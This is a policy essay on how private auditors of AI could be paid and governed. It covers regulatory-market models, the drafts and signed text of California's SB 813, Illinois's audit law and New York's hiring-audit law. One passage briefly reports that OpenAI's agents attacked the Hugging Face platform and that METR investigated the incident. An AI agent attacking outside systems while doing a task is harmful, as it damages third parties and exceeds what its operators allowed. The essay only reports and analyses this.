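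The incentive is weaker when there are few AI companies. When Bova et al. reduced the number of companies from 50 to around 10, company behaviour became more erratic and fewer auditors invested in the dilemma zone. Frontier AI has even fewer developers, between three and seven. Having only about 10 auditors made no difference, but the auditors in the model do not compete with one another. Bova et al. expect that if they did, having few auditors would reduce high-quality work even further.

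Bova et al. also tried mixing the two incentives. Vigilant incentives still worked when a tenth of the money went to bounties, but failed completely when a fifth did. The payoffs suggest that this is because a high-quality auditor receives only the vigilant part of the payment when companies are safe. Diverting a fifth of 1.2 leaves it with 0.96, which is below its cost of 1, while diverting a tenth leaves 1.08. A government could therefore probably afford some bounties, such as rewards for finding flaws in models that a rival auditor had cleared, if it kept the vigilant part above the cost of high-quality auditing.

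### The comparison with direct government regulation

Bova and colleagues compare their market with a government agency that regulates companies directly and catches unsafe ones just as often. The agency does better inside the dilemma zone, where it deters all unsafe behaviour. At lower risks, where the benefits of speed outweigh the danger in the model, the agency still catches and slows companies, which Bova and colleagues call over-regulation. Private regulators mostly stop investing there, because companies stay unsafe anyway and the regulators would lose too many payments. Bova and colleagues prefer the market because governments will often not know whether a technology is in the dilemma zone.

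This preference depends on how Bova and colleagues measure social welfare. Their basic model adds up the companies' earnings and leaves out harm to anyone else. To illustrate over-regulation, they imagine language models with an average disaster risk of about 50% and a fourfold speed advantage from skipping safety. With that advantage, the dilemma zone begins at a 75% risk, so under the model a 50% risk of disaster is worth taking. That may be reasonable if a company is risking only its own money, but it would be absurd if the disaster were a biological attack.

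Bova and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add harm to the public in a further simulation. When this harm is large, for example a fifth of society's benefit from getting AI capabilities as soon as possible, regulatory markets improve welfare much more, and over-regulation becomes unimportant once the harm is large enough. But avoiding over-regulation was the market's main advantage over the agency, so for catastrophic risks the agency's better performance inside the dilemma zone should matter more.

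The comparison also favors the agency by assuming that its officials are as skilled as private regulators and never become lax. The Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of Boeing did not meet that standard.

A higher payment leads more regulators to invest, but some of them then slow companies down when the risk is low. Bova and colleagues therefore advise a modest payment unless the possible harm to the public is large. A government that finds only half of all misses needs a payment above 2, so it cannot follow this advice without adding fines.

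### Whether later models change the result

The case against bounties assumes that companies can see how hard their regulator is looking before they decide whether to be safe. If they cannot, some will risk being unsafe, and a good regulator will still have companies to catch. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses such a game for training AI, in which one model solves problems and another decides whether to audit the answers. At equilibrium, the share of good behaviour depends on the auditor's rewards. If the auditor loses 1 point per audit, gains 2 per catch and loses nothing extra for false alarms, half of the solver's behaviour is good. Raising the reward for a catch to 10 makes 90% of it good. Punishing the solver more harshly does not change this share and makes the auditor check less. Large bounties might therefore improve safety considerably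 where companies cannot observe their regulator's effort. But the equilibrium is generally unstable, so Agarwal and colleagues keep adjusting the rewards during training.

*Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024), a successor to the regulatory-market model, also finds instability. It adds users who decide whether to adopt AI, and it gives regulators what amounts to a bounty for catching unsafe developers. In some simulations, regulators enforce the rules, developers become safe, enforcement becomes unprofitable, unsafe development returns, and the cycle repeats. With the paper's values and full adoption by users, enforcement is profitable only while more than a third of developers are unsafe.

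Alalawi and colleagues find that users can break the cycle by refusing to use AI overseen by a regulator with a bad reputation. A lax regulator then loses its income, much as it would under a vigilant incentive. This works only if enforcement is cheap enough, a condition that remains in the final journal version, *Trust AI Regulation?* (2026). The remedy is less promising for bioweapon risk because the harm would fall mostly on other people, so users would have little reason to give up a useful model.

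Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, had language models play the same game in the roles of user, developer and regulator. Making users' trust depend on the regulator's reputation encouraged safe development with GPT-4o but led to little trust with Mistral Large. Because the result depends on which model plays, it is weak evidence about real regulators.

Companies cannot choose a lenient regulator in any of these models. Bova and colleagues assign each company to a regulator, so a strict regulator never loses a client. They suggest, however, that companies may pay more to regulators they expect to treat them favourably. That would widen the profit gap between good and poor work, and if the gap grew from 1 to 2, the necessary payment would double.

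Companies in the model also ignore their position in the race. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which human players who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. A regulator good enough to deter evenly matched companies might therefore fail to deter one that is behind.

Bova and colleagues also leave capture out of the model. They argue that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of its regulators in a thriving market, but frontier AI might support only two or three regulators. They also acknowledge that a company may gain enough from being first to outbid any incentive the government offers. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates evaluators that depend on AI developers for revenue, but its results are inconclusive. Market concentration rose slightly when the simulated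 actors followed simple rules, but fell in a test of only two runs in which language models made the decisions.

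## California's SB 813: who sets the standards and who answers for them

Bova and colleagues' model uses a formula to settle which risks are worth taking, but in a real market people would have to decide how much danger from AI the public should accept. Critics fear that private regulators, whom voters cannot remove, would make that decision. A related worry is that if a private regulator's approval protects an AI company from lawsuits, people injured by its products may have to bear the loss themselves, and the company will have less reason to be careful.

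Hadfield and Clark answer the first objection by having an elected government choose the outcome targets. This works well for self-driving cars, since voters can argue about a crash rate. In the bioweapon example, however, the expert panel that interprets the target would in effect decide how much danger is tolerable. Its members would at least answer to the government that appointed them, unlike the engineers on a private standards body.

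In *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, Hadfield and Freedman think a government must itself make the value choices, set baselines that bind every company, decide who is liable for harm, and license and remove the private overseers. They draw on earlier industries. American railroads, for example, agreed among themselves on time zones and track gauges, but private bodies that tried to govern alone soon reached their limits. Hadfield and Freedman also warn that voluntary self-regulation can weaken political support for binding rules, "creating the appearance of accountability without its substance".

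Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813 as its main outside backer. Senator Jerry McNerney's bill went through several quite different versions in 2025 and 2026, and Hadfield and Freedman's list is a useful standard for judging them.

### Certificates that blocked lawsuits

Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, California's Attorney General would have designated private bodies called multistakeholder regulatory organizations (MROs) to certify AI products. Certification would have been voluntary, but if a product was certified when it injured someone or damaged property, anyone sued over the harm would have had a complete defence unless the misconduct was intentional.

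The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for an April hearing, called this near total immunity. Its example was a company that buys certified software for its self-driving vehicles, notices serious safety problems and sends the vehicles out anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable. The company would also have a reason not to look for problems, since its ignorance would make intent harder to prove.

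The bill also left most of the value choices to the MROs. The Attorney General would have to judge whether an applicant's plan ensured "acceptable mitigation of risk", but the bill did not define "acceptable" and barred the Attorney General from modifying the plan. Each MRO would develop its own measurable standards and audit its own independence from the AI industry. A coalition of civil-society groups, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, objected that legislators were handing over government authority without clear instructions. The coalition added that a developer would keep its immunity even while the Attorney General was trying to remove the MRO that had certified its product.

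According to the committee's analysis, Fathom hoped to become an MRO itself and estimated that it was one of only a handful of organisations with the necessary expertise. The people who design such a scheme are likely to be among the few who could run it, so this isn't proof of bad faith. But the bill required the Attorney General to designate at least one MRO, and with so few candidates, the state would have had little power to turn one down or insist on a better plan.

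The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, made the best argument against the immunity. Courts can already consider whether a company followed good safety standards when they decide whether it took proper care. If an MRO's standards were sound, a careful developer would often win without the immunity. The immunity would matter most when the standards were poor, and then the injured person would bear the loss from the MRO's mistake. Supporters of the bill valued legal clarity, and a voluntary scheme does need some way to attract companies, but the immunity would attract them by weakening the legal claims of people who never agreed to the scheme.

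Industry groups opposed the bill too. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that it gave no objective criteria for terms such as "significant harm" and "heightened care". The Chamber and the trade association TechNet also thought the MROs would leave out the industry's expertise. The civil-society groups, by contrast, wanted a stricter test of the MROs' independence from the industry.

McNerney agreed to replace the immunity with a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care. A person who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care. Under the presumption, a court would start by assuming that the developer of a certified product had taken such care, and the injured person could overturn the assumption with evidence. The injured person would need evidence even without the presumption, but most of the evidence about how a company trained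 and tested a model is inside the company. The presumption would therefore help developers most against people who had not yet been able to obtain those records. It was still much narrower than the immunity, and it protected only developers, not the businesses that used their products.

Hadfield and Freedman support a similar presumption in a bill introduced in Ohio. They see it as one way to create demand for verification soon, along with cheaper insurance and purchasing rules that favour verified products. A full regulatory market does not need the presumption, because the law would require companies to hire a private regulator, and it could do so without limiting injured people's right to sue. The objection about lost remedies is therefore much stronger against voluntary schemes than against Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

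### A state commission, briefly

In January 2026 McNerney replaced the MROs with independent verification organizations (IVOs) and gave a new state commission the power to designate them. IVOs would still certify products, but the bill no longer offered developers a presumption of reasonable care. TechNet now complained that the scheme lacked clear incentives.

Official documents differ on who would have made the rules. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists adopting regulations among the powers of IVOs. The bill's official digest, which CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives that power to the commission. The difference matters because a private body that could write regulations would be the clearest case of the democratic deficit. The digest's account is more plausible, since it describes regulations needed to administer the bill and mentions them alongside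 the fees the commission could charge IVOs.

By the summer the bill had moved closer to Hadfield and Freedman's list. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes a seven-member commission that would write two tiers of standards. Minimum compliance standards would test whether an AI system met California law. Advanced safety standards would test whether it went substantially further, and would include criteria for judging whether the system's risk was "appropriate" given its purpose, the people it affected, and the likelihood and severity of harm. Two members would come from AI businesses. The others would include the Attorney General and representatives of workers and civil society.

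Although the standards were voluntary and "appropriate" is hardly more precise than "acceptable", a public body would have had to define the word for particular kinds of AI, and the public could have challenged its definition. The Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, replied that seven people could not know enough about every field that uses AI. It also asked whether the commission would have to follow the state's ordinary rule-making procedure, with public comment and court review, which was a fair question about accountability. The committee's staff suggested answering both points by having working groups draft the standards and putting the results through that procedure.

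Amendments on 24 August instead removed the commission and both tiers of standards. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, welcomed the removal in a letter the next day but continued to oppose the bill. It considered a state scheme premature while methods of auditing AI are still developing. It also objected that the state could designate IVOs without requiring a minimum level of experience or independent validation of their methods. Both criticisms have some force, but they are also reasons to set standards for the IVOs' work. The alliance preferred international standards, with companies running their own risk management programmes and impact assessments.

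The trade association's letter is weak evidence that OpenAI, as a member, wanted the commission removed. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, OpenAI and Anthropic had both publicly supported an Illinois bill that required independent audits. A company may back strict rules in one state while its trade association opposes looser ones in another.

### What the signed law requires

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. He also signed a companion law, AB 1405, which sets up a state registry of AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). The final text of SB 813 defines an IVO as an AI auditor that the state has designated as expert in assessing AI risks (reproduced in GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria for choosing IVOs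 and the procedures for suspending or removing them.

| | Regulatory market | SB 813, March 2025 | SB 813 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the required results | The government | Each MRO, in a plan that the Attorney General approves | Nobody |
| Must companies take part? | Yes | No | No |
| What the private body can do to a client | Impose requirements and fines | Withdraw a certificate | Nothing beyond its audit |
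| Can harm or missed targets cost the private body its position? | Yes | Yes, if a certified product causes significant harm | Harm is not a listed ground |

The signed law therefore keeps only one of the main parts of a regulatory market, government approval of the private bodies, and in a weaker form than before. The agency must consider grounds for removal such as conflicts of interest, false statements, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. Another listed ground is conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence, which could perhaps include a series of disasters. But the law does not direct the agency to look at what happens after an IVO has approved a product.

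An IVO may charge the company it assesses a reasonable market rate, but neither the fee nor its amount may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favourable report, but a company can still leave a strict IVO for a lenient one the next year. The law also requires the agency to consider whether an IVO's financial relationships affect its judgement, but doesn't limit how much of an IVO's income can come from one client.

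To help identify standards, the agency must convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Including the engineers makes sense because they know the technology and can challenge one another's claims. But the law guarantees no seats to consumers or workers, and the agency need only consult, "as appropriate", groups that represent them. The working groups could therefore discuss how much risk is acceptable without anyone representing the people who would bear it.

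Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature. The report must summarise the IVO's methods and describe any changes in its funding, its conflict-of-interest policies or the information in its application. It need not include audit findings, so legislators could read every report without learning whether any of the audited systems were safe. The IVO may remove trade secrets and information that could endanger security if it describes and justifies the cuts and keeps the full version for five years.

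Injured people fare much better under the signed law than under the bill of March 2025. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an auditor followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. A court can take the audit into account and still find the company negligent. The wording has two weaknesses. It refers to whether an audit took place rather than to its result, so a company might cite an audit that found serious problems, although the injured person could then ask to see the findings. And as the Business Software Alliance pointed out, the law does not explain who identifies a standard or how. The alliance had welcomed the removal of provisions for the state to write the standards itself.

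The alliance also feared that companies would feel pressure to buy audits as protection against lawsuits. Supporters of the scheme see this pressure as an advantage, because the law gives companies few other reasons to hire an IVO. The strength of the pressure will depend on how much weight judges give the audits.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois had gone further two months earlier. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) explains that the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. A developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's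 emergency management agency. A developer that fails to get the audit done faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company the act covers, $3 million is about 0.6% of a year's revenue.

The act requires developers to buy private oversight, which California's bill did not, but it sets no outcome target. Legislators limited the risks it covers to those of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage, but they did not say how likely such an incident may be. Each developer writes its own safety framework, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, so a company with a cautious framework and one with a permissive framework could both pass.

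The act provides stronger public accountability than the California law because the auditor's findings reach officials who can sue. But only the Attorney General can enforce it. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the act creates no private right of action, so an injured person cannot sue a company for breaking it.

A discussion draft in Congress, the Great American AI Act, would combine the two approaches. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, a federal centre would license IVOs and could revoke their licences. Large frontier developers would have to hire an IVO twice a year, and the centre would receive the results and could refer them to the Attorney General. This is closer to a regulatory market than either state law, though the IVOs would mainly check whether developers comply with the act and whether each developer's own framework is adequate.

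### Paying for an independent investigation

An auditor can refuse a company's money and still need its help. In 2026 METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR took no payment from OpenAI, in line with its usual policy, but accepted free credits for running OpenAI's models and estimated that it had used about $400,000 worth (METR, 2026). In *California is deciding who may verify AI*, Stan (2026) connected this arrangement to the SB 813 debate.

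These credits cannot pay salaries, and METR disclosed them, so they create a weaker tie than a fee would. But without them, an investigator would have needed a large sum from elsewhere to run the same experiments. SB 813 would let an IVO accept a market-rate fee from OpenAI as well, which METR's own policy ruled out. The bill would not have governments pay evaluators or arrange pooled funding for them. Anthropic suggested these options in a June 2026 policy framework, according to the Assembly committee's analysis, so that no evaluator would depend on a single developer.

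### New York's hiring audits

The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), published six days after Newsom signed SB 813, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that required audits of AI hiring tools but seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

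Since July 2023 the law, known as Local Law 144, has required employers that use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to hire an independent auditor every year and publish the results. The audits compare how applicants of different sexes and racial groups fare. Employers that break the law can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. Yet the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studied the auditors' experience, could identify only about 20 employers in the city that had completed and published an audit. Tanigawa-Lau, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) later collected all the public audits they could find, 116 in total.

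The low numbers do not prove that most employers broke the law, because many may not use the tools it covers. *Null Compliance* (2024) highlights how much discretion such a law gives the companies it regulates. The audits were also hard to find. Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes trained student investigators searching website footers, drop-down menus and FAQs, which few job applicants would do.

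After an audit criticized the city's enforcement, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) told employers that they might face more investigations and higher penalties. But more enforcement would mostly produce more published bias audits. As the Ada Lovelace Institute points out, the law never required employers to stop using a biased tool, so a company whose audit revealed discrimination could publish the result and keep using the tool.
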